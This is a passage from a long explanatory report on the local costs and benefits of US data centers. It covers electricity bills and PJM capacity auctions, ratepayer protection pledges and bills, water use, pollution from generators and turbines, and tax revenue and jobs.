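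Counts of data center moratoriums can quickly go out of date. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause, apparently the first by any county in the state, and a developer sued for $100 million. In June the county repealed the pause and adopted an approval procedure instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). A count of every moratorium passed would still include Hill County, although developers can now apply to build there.

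## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

Vice President Vance attributed almost all of the backlash to places where data centers had raised electricity bills. Many bills have gone up, but data centers are only one possible cause, and in some places they have probably kept rates down. The best evidence that they cost other customers money comes from the PJM grid in the eastern United States.

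### How a data center can change a household's bill

A large data center needs a substation and usually a new stretch of high-voltage line. The utility builds them and recovers the cost by billing the developer or by adding it to the transmission charges that all its customers pay. Households that share the cost pay it off over several decades, along with interest and the utility's profit.

The data center also needs power at the times of year when everyone else needs it most. PJM prepares for those peaks by paying power plant owners to have their plants available, a service called capacity. It sets the price in an auction, normally held three years ahead. If PJM forecasts more demand and few new plants are on offer, the price goes up, even for a family whose own use hasn't changed.

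Electricity itself can become more expensive too, because the grid operator has to run costlier plants for more hours. Where utilities own power plants, as in Virginia, a utility may build a new plant and include its cost in customers' rates for decades, even if the data center closes early.

But a data center can also lower other people's rates. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, and a big new customer helps pay for it. For example, a utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $500 million has a fixed cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. A 300-megawatt campus running around the clock would buy another 2.6 million megawatt-hours. If the utility needed no new equipment, its fixed cost would fall to about $40 per megawatt-hour. If the campus required equipment costing $131 million a year, the figure would return to $50. If the equipment cost more than that, other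 customers would pay more than before, unless the utility charged the campus a higher rate.

### The cost of connecting data centers

Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, read utilities' 2024 filings from seven PJM states. He found 130 projects to connect data centers directly to the high-voltage grid, according to *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025). In more than 95% of them, the utility passed the entire connection cost on to local customers, for a total of $4.3 billion.

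According to the group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, many of the connections cost $25 million to $100 million, and some of the money paid for transformers on the data centers' own property. Jacobs (2025) later counted another $3 billion in costs that utilities shifted to customers in 2025.

These totals look smaller per person. The group treats the $4.3 billion as the amount passed on to customers, which would be about $66 for each of PJM's 65 million people. If it is instead the cost of all the projects, and customers bear 95% of it, their share is about $4.1 billion, or $63 each. Utilities collect that over decades, so at a 7% return over 40 years, each person would pay roughly $4.70 a year, or about $190 in total.

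Households owe less than that figure because businesses and the data centers themselves share the cost through the transmission charges that all customers pay. But the figure covers only one year of projects, and each further year adds to it.

These costs also fall unevenly. A utility typically spreads them among all customers in its area, Utility Dive reported, so people far from the new data centers may pay almost nothing. Virginia and Ohio account for about three-quarters of the total. Virginia's $1.9 billion comes to around $215 per resident, compared with about $1.50 in New Jersey, where the projects cost $14.5 million.

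### What happened to capacity prices

PJM's customers have paid much more for capacity than for connections. The prices in this table come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last column shows what a household would pay each month if it needed 2 kilowatts of capacity and its supplier passed on the full auction price.

| Year of supply (June to May) | Auction price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost of 2 kilowatts |
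|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $1.76 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $16.42 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $20.02 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $20.28 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $19.77 |

Temporary caps held down the last three prices, which would otherwise have been higher.

Joseph Bowring runs Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. He told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38%. He put their share of charges from the last four auctions at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%. The estimates compare what the auctions cost with what they would have cost without data centers' demand.

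For the household in the table, 38% would be about $7.50 a month from June 2028. The real effect should be smaller, because part of the $6.3 billion pays for capacity that data centers will use themselves. Some households will also pay less because suppliers that own their plants or have separate contracts are not exposed to the auction price for that power (PJM, 2026).

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for ones that did not exist yet, Utility Dive reported. PJM has to buy capacity early because power plants take years to build. But if the data centers are never built, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

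Events since the July auction suggest this is a real danger. The auction left PJM short of its reliability target, so PJM planned to buy extra power. Maryland's consumer advocate said the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

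Then utilities lowered their forecasts for large new users. By November, PJM's planned purchase looked like it might shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If PJM had bought the full amount on its original schedule, customers might now be committed to paying for power that their utilities no longer expect to need.

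The monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to delay its next regular auction until it takes more data centers out of the forecast. They say going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). Advocates from five states took the request to FERC. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that PJM wants to hold the auction on December 9 as planned and says the price cap protects customers. This would be the last of the four auctions the cap covers.

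High prices should eventually attract new power plants and bring prices back down, but so far they have attracted few. The July auction secured more than 138,000 megawatts, of which only about 525 came from new or upgraded plants, according to Power Magazine. New Jersey's investigation found that investors were hesitating because they did not know how much data center demand would materialize or how PJM might change its market rules.

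### Other reasons for higher bills in PJM

Capacity is only one part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale cost rose 46% in the first seven months of 2026, from $79.57 to $116.53 per megawatt-hour, although average demand grew only 2.2% (Utility Dive, 2026). The market monitor put data centers' share of the total at 9% (Howland, 2026), or about $5 billion, while the total bill rose by more than $18 billion from a year earlier.

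By that estimate, most of the increase had causes other than data centers. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported that energy, meaning the electricity itself, made up 63.5% of wholesale costs in the first half of the year and had become 47.7% more expensive. It also noted that data centers caused only part of the rise in capacity costs. Bowring argues that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs. If the 9% leaves out some of those increases, data centers' share could be larger.

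Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on data centers and their power use, mainly blame PJM's auction design and modeling for the roughly 20% rise in the region's power bills. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

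This finding and the market monitor's could both be right. Bowring's figures show what the same auctions would have cost without data centers, while Boswall and colleagues estimate what the region would have paid with data centers and a better model. Data centers and the existing model could both have raised costs. A resident who wants lower bills could reasonably ask for better auction rules as well as fewer data centers.

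### Studies that found lower prices

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared electricity prices across states between 2019 and 2024. They found that average prices, adjusted for inflation, generally fell in the states where electricity use grew the most. This is expected when a grid has spare capacity, because its fixed costs are spread over more electricity sales.

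The finding is strong evidence against the claim that data centers always raise bills. It doesn't prove that they lower bills, because companies prefer to build where power is already cheap. A statewide average price can also fall when large users, who usually pay less per unit, buy a bigger share of the electricity, even if the average household pays the same rate as before.

More importantly, the comparison stops in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. Utilities with spare plants and lines could serve the early data centers cheaply. Utilities that have used up their spare plants and lines have to build more, and new equipment costs more than equipment that customers have partly paid off.

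Virginia's experience fits this explanation. The state has more data centers than any other, and in 2024 its legislature's audit commission found that data centers had so far paid their share of costs. But the commission also estimated that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's Dominion Energy bill by 2040. Utilities would have to build power plants and lines quickly, and under existing rates other customers would pay part of the cost.

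More recent work in Pennsylvania also describes a grid with little spare capacity. In September 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published a study by the consulting firm Synapse. In the study's introduction, the commission blamed rising prices on fast growth in demand, particularly from data centers, at a time when old plants were retiring and new ones were slow to come online. The region's demand had barely grown for nearly 20 years before that.

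Some forecasts are much higher. NRDC, an environmental group, projected in *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns* that capacity costs in PJM would rise by a cumulative $163 billion through 2033, or $70 a month for the average household. If all of PJM's roughly 27 million households paid that much, they would pay more than $22 billion a year, well above the entire cost of the latest auction. The projection therefore holds only if prices rise far above the current cap. That could happen once the cap expires, but prices that high would also give developers a strong reason to build plants and states a strong reason to intervene.

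### Special rates for data centers

The most common remedy is a large-load tariff, a separate electricity rate for very large users. It usually requires a data center to sign a long contract, put up money in advance and pay for most of the power it has reserved even if it uses less. In 2025, for example, Ohio's regulators required new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested.

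A tariff like this protects other customers if a data center closes early or never reaches its planned size. Like the deposits Texas asks for, it also discourages speculative requests, which should make forecasts more accurate.

These tariffs have supporters in both parties. In Ohio, Representatives David Thomas, a Republican, and Tristan Rader, a Democrat, proposed statewide minimum terms for data centers' power contracts, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Reps. Thomas, Rader Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Shield Ohio Ratepayers*. A Delaware bill would protect other customers and might require data centers to cut their power use when the grid is under strain. WHYY's *Delaware lawmakers aim to make data centers pay higher rates* quotes the bill's sponsor, Frank Burns, who worries about people who depend on medical equipment at home.

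A state's tariff can't stop data centers from raising a regional capacity price. A utility can charge a data center for every wire and transformer it needs, but other customers will still pay more if the auction price goes up. Bowring therefore wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that don't, PJM would buy capacity in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would no longer pay for capacity bought for data centers that never open, and the data centers would get a dependable supply.

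Data center companies could fairly object that they have to leave the main auction while a new steel mill can stay. The best justification is that data centers' demand is much larger and harder to predict. Federal rules may change too. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes to how they connect large users.

### Can anyone enforce the Ratepayer Protection Pledge?

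Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. By mid-September, more than 300 companies and utilities had signed.

The companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades. The American Public Power Association notes that the power must be "new or otherwise additive". This matters because a company that bought the output of an existing plant would leave less electricity for everyone else. The signers also agreed to negotiate separate rates and to pay them whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability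 with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

The pledge is not a regulation, as Power Magazine explains in *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The law firm Perkins Coie calls it "industry self-commitment" in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. A family whose bill goes up has no obvious way to hold a signer to the pledge and would struggle to show which company caused the increase.

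Parts of the pledge could still become enforceable. If a company agrees to a separate rate and a state regulator approves it, the utility can demand payment and the regulator can enforce the terms. The protection then comes from the contract or tariff. The pledge may make companies more willing to agree to one, since refusing would embarrass them.

*Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted from the start that the pledge would protect households from higher bills. Bowring says even sincere companies cannot keep it in PJM under the current rules, because their demand remains in the same auction as everyone else's.

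### Data centers with their own power plants

A company could avoid these problems by building a power plant that isn't connected to the grid. Representative Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, has introduced the House companion to Senator Cotton's bill for such plants. The legislation would exempt them from federal electricity regulation as long as the companies paid the whole cost, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*.

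A data center fully separate from the grid would need no shared lines and would not add to the capacity PJM has to buy, so this remedy is stronger than a promise to pay. But Food & Water Watch's objection about paying for the lines still applies. In a region with spare capacity, households might be better off if the data center connected and paid a fair rate.

Private gas plants also compete with ordinary power stations for gas. If they push up its price, they can raise other people's electricity bills even without buying electricity from the grid or selling to it. Their pollution is a separate concern for people who live nearby.

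Many companies will want to run their own power plant most of the time and keep the grid as a backup. That arrangement can be the worst one for other customers unless the company pays for the backup. The utility has to keep lines and plants ready for a data center that buys very little electricity, and the data center could easily need that power at the same time as everyone else.

### Riley's bill and the one the House passed

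On September 16, the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks states to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reported that steelmakers dropped their objections after a committee narrowed the bill to data centers. Two weeks later, the bill failed in the Senate, where a 57–43 vote to take it up fell short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

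Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless". States would have had to start a review within a year and finish it within two, but could have rejected the idea. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, thought the bill usefully expressed support for what states were already doing, but expected its direct effect to be limited. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners agreed that it would "largely reinforce" the spread of large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

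Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill on July 13 with Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican. Data center proposals in Lansing and Oneonta, both in Riley's district, are in dispute. The bill, the *Fair Allocation of Infrastructure Responsibility for Data Act* (2026), covers data centers with a peak demand above 75 megawatts. Riley's office says it would bar utilities from charging households and small businesses for the power plants, lines and other upgrades those centers need.

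Riley's bill uses the same 1978 law as the House bill and could not impose a binding prohibition. Under current law, Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates, as Gold (2026) explains in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*. State regulators would have six months to begin considering Riley's standard and a year to decide, according to PRIA's *FAIR Data Act*, and they could still reject it.

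Under Riley's bill, a state that let utilities shift data center costs to households would lose some federal money for running its regulatory agency. That puts more pressure on states to agree than the House bill does, though a state eager for data centers might accept the loss. Riley's bill doesn't cover city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which serve many rural areas. It probably wouldn't stop a higher capacity price from reaching households either, because they pay that price for their own share of capacity.

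The House had not voted on Riley's bill by late August, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Under one of its lesser-known provisions, data center owners who tell a community that they will lower its electric bills would have to report every year how much households and small businesses had actually saved. Those reports could help settle future arguments over rates.

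## What data centers do to local water and air

Opponents of data centers mention water about as often as electricity, and people who live near gas turbines also worry about the air. The harm a data center does depends on its cooling system, its power source and how dry the area is, and choices that reduce one harm often increase another.

### How a data center uses water

Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, which has to go outdoors. In most large data centers, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and a loop of chilled water takes it to equipment outside. With evaporative cooling, that equipment is usually a tower that sprays warm water into moving air, where some of it evaporates and takes heat with it. The tower needs a steady supply of water to replace what evaporates and to flush out the minerals left behind.

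A closed-loop cooling system that releases heat through a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, needs little water after it is first filled. Masanet (2026) calculates in *Estimating data center water use* that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt center takes about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

A "closed-loop" cooling system can still consume water. The liquid near the chips can circulate in a closed loop while a tower outside evaporates water, and some closed-loop towers spray water over the outside of their pipes. A town promised closed-loop cooling would need to ask how the system releases heat outdoors to know whether it will consume water.

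Estimates of water use also differ in what they count. Some count withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, while others count only consumption, the part that doesn't come back, usually because it evaporates. Some studies add indirect use, mainly the water that power plants need to generate a data center's electricity. A power plant that takes in river water and returns it warmer can withdraw more than 200 liters per kilowatt-hour, whereas typical estimates of power plants' consumption are below 5 liters.

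### The national totals

US data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). That was three times as much as in 2014. The newest estimate, in the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), is 17 to 19 billion gallons a year.

The US Geological Survey estimated that irrigation consumed about 73 billion gallons of water a day in 2015, more than 1,500 times as much as data centers did in 2023. The Congressional Research Service also repeats an estimate that data centers account for about 2% of the country's water consumption. That share is hard to reconcile with the agency's own figure of 17 billion gallons, which is less than 0.1% of what irrigation alone consumes in a year.

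Generating the electricity for data centers consumed another 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to an analysis that the Water Foundation cites. That is more than 4 liters per kilowatt-hour, so it probably includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Analysts disagree about how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity generation, since people also use reservoirs for irrigation and flood control. Masanet shows that the estimate for US hydropower can be 84 liters per kilowatt-hour or about 4, depending on the method.

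Both kinds of water use will probably grow. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will more than triple between 2024 and 2030. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li et al., 2026) projects that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons of water a year on site by 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate, or about half that if they become much more efficient. Using other assumptions, based on figures from published studies, Masanet gets anything from 17 billion to nearly 400 billion gallons for the same year.

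### Did early reporting exaggerate the problem?

In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) suggest that "misleading early reporting" may have exaggerated concerns about water. Some published numbers are certainly too high to be for cooling. In *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, Amir (2026) gives a figure of 10.4 million acre-feet, or about 3.4 trillion gallons. Even at 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, the highest national average in the projections Masanet reviewed, all US data centers together would have consumed less than 130 billion gallons in 2024.

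Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called a claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water "totally insane", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*. He also says that growing one California almond takes as much water as 38,000 queries. A fact check summarized in Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* rated that comparison mostly false and put the likely number at 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

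Altman also says a very large modern data center uses about as much water as an office building. This could be true of a center with dry coolers, where sinks and toilets may account for much of the water use. It isn't true of data centers in general, because 56% of them worldwide still use some form of evaporative cooling (Fortune, 2026). Experts told CalMatters they could not check Altman's figures because the industry publishes so little data.

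Critics of early reporting are right that data centers are not depleting the country's water supply. But national water use is a poor guide to the effect on a single valley, because moving water over long distances is rarely practical.

### Why a small national share can strain one place

Two-thirds of the data centers built since 2022 are in areas that were already short of water, according to the Water Foundation. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service counted 66 data centers completed or under construction in central Arizona. Phoenix, Tucson, Scottsdale and Mesa all have many data centers and get much of their water from the overused Colorado River. In New Mexico, building Project Jupiter would take 200 million gallons of water. That is only about 1% of what the nation's data centers consume in a year, but it would come from a valley where farmers already have to cut back.

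A data center also returns less of its water than most customers do. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other users of public water systems. The water those other users return is mostly sewage, which a plant can treat and release for people downstream.

Demand on the hottest days can be a bigger problem than the yearly total. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when household use also peaks. A utility has to build its pipes, pumps and treatment plants to meet demand on the peak day. Ordinary customers use about 1.5 to 2.5 times their average that day, while data centers use from 3 to more than 30 times theirs, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons a day at peak for one Wisconsin site that would use an average of 23,000. Microsoft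 could truthfully tell residents that the site uses little water over a year, but the utility would still need the capacity to supply about 30 times the site's average use.

In Newton County, Georgia, a request for 6 million gallons of water a day for a data center could have used up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers could need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new peak water capacity by 2030. For comparison, New York City supplies about a billion gallons on an average day.

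They value that capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion. The companies could afford this, but a small town's water system often can't. Even with the money, adding capacity can take years. One data center in Indiana may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when its full water supply arrives. In a basin where farmers and cities already use all the water, a bigger pipe can supply a data center only by taking water from them.

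ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) accepts that location matters and proposes that states review large projects watershed by watershed and require each data center to disclose its water use. Both would help, because residents often can't find out how much water a project will take. Water contracts between cities and developers can include confidentiality clauses, and the federal government has never systematically assessed data centers' water use. The data organization USAFacts wrote in *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (October 2026) that not much data exists. California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 to make data centers more transparent, according to Abridged's *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026).

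### Diesel generators

Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures and test them regularly. The engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Each generator may run only a few hours a year, but a cluster of data centers can have a great many generators.

*Health-Informed Computing* (2024) modeled the health effects of pollution from data centers' generators in Virginia. The researchers assumed that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and estimated that the pollution could contribute to about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 13 to 19 premature deaths a year, some of them in counties far from any data center.

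These deaths are estimates, and the total depends heavily on the 10% assumption. If the generators emitted 5%, the harm would be roughly half as large. A long blackout could make it much larger. If every data center generator in Northern Virginia ran at its permitted maximum, their nitrogen oxide emissions could exceed half of what all sources in the region emit in a year.

### The gas turbines at Southaven

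Gas turbines that power a data center every day pose a different problem from backup generators. The best-documented case is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The first turbines arrived there in August 2025 to power Colossus 2, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. By May 2026 the site could generate about as much power as the country's largest nuclear reactor.

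In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to compare levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, within 5 kilometers of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometers away. Between April and July 2026, the difference was larger than on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025, by an amount equal to about half of the earlier nitrogen dioxide level near the site. Measurements from a second satellite also showed an increase, which was the most unusual among 656 urban locations across the country.

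The evidence that the turbines caused it is strong. Pollution rose as more turbines arrived, and it spread downwind and built up when the wind was weak. Two ordinary power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase. However, a satellite measures the nitrogen dioxide in a whole column of air, not the concentration people breathe at ground level, and the nearest recently active government monitor for the gas is 25 kilometers away.

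The health estimate is less certain because it comes from a model. The researchers calculated emissions from the turbines' types and running times, then modeled how nitrogen oxides form fine particles and where those particles travel. They estimate about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The estimated number of deaths nearly doubles when they use a more recent study of how particles affect health. Neither figure includes harm from ozone, childhood asthma or soot emitted directly by the turbines, so the full harm is probably larger.

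About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. This supports AI Now's argument that a project moved across the state line can still pollute the same people's air. More than 80% of the estimated deaths would occur outside Mississippi, whose officials decide what the turbines may emit.

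Those officials concluded in July 2025 that the turbines were mobile equipment and so didn't need the permits that a power plant needs. In July 2026, the state and the operator agreed on an order that lets most of the turbines stay for about a year but doesn't cap their total emissions or require continuous monitoring. Yet the state's permit for a permanent gas plant on the same site requires continuous monitoring and selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Across the state line, the permit for 15 turbines at an earlier Musk data center in Memphis also requires this equipment.

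The Southaven turbines without pollution-control equipment generated 78% of the site's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that adding the equipment to those turbines would prevent about 88% of the deaths from turbine pollution. On a new turbine, the health benefits take nine or ten years to exceed the cost, far longer than a temporary turbine stays in one place. If Mississippi counted only the benefits to its own residents, they would not exceed the cost even in 30 years, so a state acting in its own interest may allow pollution that is worth preventing when benefits to people in other states are included.

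Grid power also causes pollution, much of it from coal. When the researchers included sulfur dioxide and soot, the turbines did about as much damage per megawatt-hour as grid power. With better pollution controls, the turbines would do less damage. But switching from the grid to turbines means that people living near the turbines breathe more of the pollution.

### Remedies that conflict

Dry cooling can use considerably more electricity than evaporative cooling. One company says that using evaporative rather than dry cooling at its new Louisiana campuses will cut their electricity demand by 25 to 35% during summer peaks. A town that insists on dry cooling may therefore add to demand when the grid is most strained, which can raise other people's bills.

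Dry cooling can save water overall even though it uses more electricity. Suppose a data center stops evaporating 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour but needs a quarter more electricity, from a power plant that consumes 2 liters per kilowatt-hour. The power plant uses an extra half liter, so the net saving is one liter. The plant's water may also come from a wetter place than the data center's.

Newer AI chips should make this trade-off easier. Liquid at 45°C can cool some of them, so a dry cooler can work without a refrigeration unit until the air outside reaches about 40°C (104°F), according to Masanet. In most climates, the air stays below that temperature for most of the year. Phoenix gets hotter than that in summer, so a data center there would still need extra cooling on the days when electricity is scarcest.

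Private gas plants reduce data centers' demand on the grid but pollute the local air, which led to the "gas cloud" complaint in Tyler, Texas. Dry cooling adds to the pollution, because a center that generates its own power has to burn more gas to run it.

| Remedy | What it helps | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cooling | On-site water use, especially on hot days | Electricity demand, and pollution if the power comes from fossil fuels |
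| Recycled wastewater for cooling | Supplies of drinking water | Competition with others who want the recycled water |
| Storage tanks filled before hot days | Peak demand on the water system | Little, but the center consumes as much water over the year |
| On-site gas plant | Demand on the grid | Local air and, often, the climate |
| Catalytic controls on turbines | Nitrogen oxide pollution | Cost, and some ammonia that escapes into the air |

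### What this means for opponents who want different things

A developer can use these trade-offs to split the opposition. Offering dry cooling and a private gas plant would meet the main demands of farmers worried about water and families worried about their electric bills. But the plant would leave people living beside its turbines worse off and give environmental groups concerned about climate change a new reason to object.

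In a March 2026 survey by Clark and colleagues, more than 45% of Americans named electricity as their biggest environmental concern about data centers, compared with 27% who named water use and 12% who named groundwater contamination. In Gallup's April survey, 16% of opponents mentioned pollution, and many of them meant noise, according to *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026). But air pollution led Black residents of Memphis to organize against a data center before most of the country was paying attention.

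Residents of a single town may all care most about the same thing. Differences in priorities matter more when a coalition has to agree on conditions for a whole state. A statewide rule requiring dry cooling would help a dry county but could mean more gas turbines in another. Some demands avoid this problem because the company bears most of the cost. Farmers, ratepayers and people near the turbines could all ask developers to disclose peak water use, pay for new water pipes and install catalytic controls. Food & Water Watch would still object to the gas plants because those controls don't reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

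## What communities gain in jobs and tax revenue

Trump tells towns that data centers bring enormous numbers of jobs and enormous tax revenue. The evidence for the revenue is stronger. Taxes on data centers can fund a county's schools and let it tax residents less, but the centers employ few people for their size once construction ends. How much a county collects depends largely on what it taxes and which taxes its officials have agreed to waive.

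### Property tax

Counties tax a data center's land and buildings, and some also tax the equipment inside. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 250 data centers, charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of equipment, compared with $0.805 for every $100 of a home's value, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. At those rates, the tax on equipment assessed at $1 billion would be $41.5 million a year, about as much as the tax on 7,400 homes assessed at $700,000 each, but without the children those homes would add to local schools.

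Data centers pay 45% of Loudoun County's local taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis by the local group Loudoun Coalition. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* puts the revenue at more than $1 billion, or over $2,200 for each of the county's roughly 440,000 residents. The money has helped Loudoun lower its tax rates over the years. In its 2027 budget, the county gave the schools the extra $105 million they asked for, cut the tax rate on vehicles and left the rate on homes unchanged. The average homeowner's bill still rose $141 because home values had increased.

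Other Virginia counties have benefited too. Prince William County expects $549.7 million from data centers in 2027, up from about $52 million in 2020, Potomac Local reported. Louisa County used its data center revenue to cut its personal property tax, according to Cville Right Now.

Supporters think a rural county has even more to gain because it starts with so little. Chris Clark, who heads the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, says a data center under construction in his home county will add more to the property tax base than all the county's residents combined. He considers the small workforce an advantage because a data center doesn't fill the schools or increase demand for housing. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* also reports his example of a south Georgia community that lost its biggest employer and 70% of its tax base, and is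 now trying to attract a data center. Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, worries more about what would happen to the town's roads and high school without development.

Supporters' best argument is property tax revenue, which they can cite when opponents say a data center brings too few jobs to be worth having. But the argument holds only if the county values the property accurately and taxes it. AJC (2026) reported that critics have accused Georgia's Fulton County of assessing data centers too low, which may have cost the county millions of dollars.

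### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. Meta's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 operating jobs, according to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025) reported that the state's sales tax exemption had led to 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs.

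Construction jobs are temporary but still valuable. An electrician can move on to the next site, and a region that keeps building can provide work for years. The benefit to the host town is less certain, because some workers live elsewhere and leave when the project ends.

Union leaders say the permanent jobs matter too. Mike Gage of the Nebraska State AFL-CIO told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that a data center built decades ago in Council Bluffs, Iowa, still employs about 60 people. This is good evidence that the jobs can last. Sixty jobs make little difference in a city of more than 60,000, but they would matter much more in a town the size of Murdock.

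Gage's worry about AI replacing workers is separate from how many people a data center employs. An office worker in Nebraska could lose a job to AI running in Texas, so a county's decision to accept or refuse a data center has little effect on its own workers' risk of being replaced. That risk is a reason to regulate AI nationally, or to support a national halt, but it has little bearing on what a particular site would do for its neighbors.

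### What Project Jupiter promises

Job projections for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico have grown since Doña Ana County approved it. The developers originally predicted up to 750 permanent jobs. In January 2026 Oracle doubled that to "up to 1,500", saying a center built for AI needs a larger team, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*. But Oracle (2026) later described the 1,500 jobs as "onsite or in the community", so some may be with other employers. Deceleration reported that the county's agreement requires only 750 full-time workers.

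The $165 billion project would cost $110 million per job if it creates all 1,500 jobs, or $220 million per job if it creates only the 750 that the agreement requires. Food & Water Watch uses the same measure to criticize data centers in Virginia, where it puts investment at $13 million per job.

These figures are of little use for judging what a town gains, although they make the project look wasteful. Most of the $165 billion will buy computer equipment made elsewhere, so it would never have become local wages. The total also includes replacing the computers three times, at intervals of five to seven years, so it counts four sets of equipment but only one workforce. If chip prices doubled, investment per job would rise sharply even if the number of jobs in the county stayed the same.

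Residents can better judge what a data center brings by looking at how many jobs go to local people, what those jobs pay and how much money reaches the county and its schools. Nearly 700 New Mexico residents had worked at the Project Jupiter site by July, and the project had generated $10 million in county tax revenue since January, according to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Will Bring More Than $4.7 Billion to New Mexico* (2026). The project's agreement gives county residents preference for jobs, and officials are planning a training program with the local community college.

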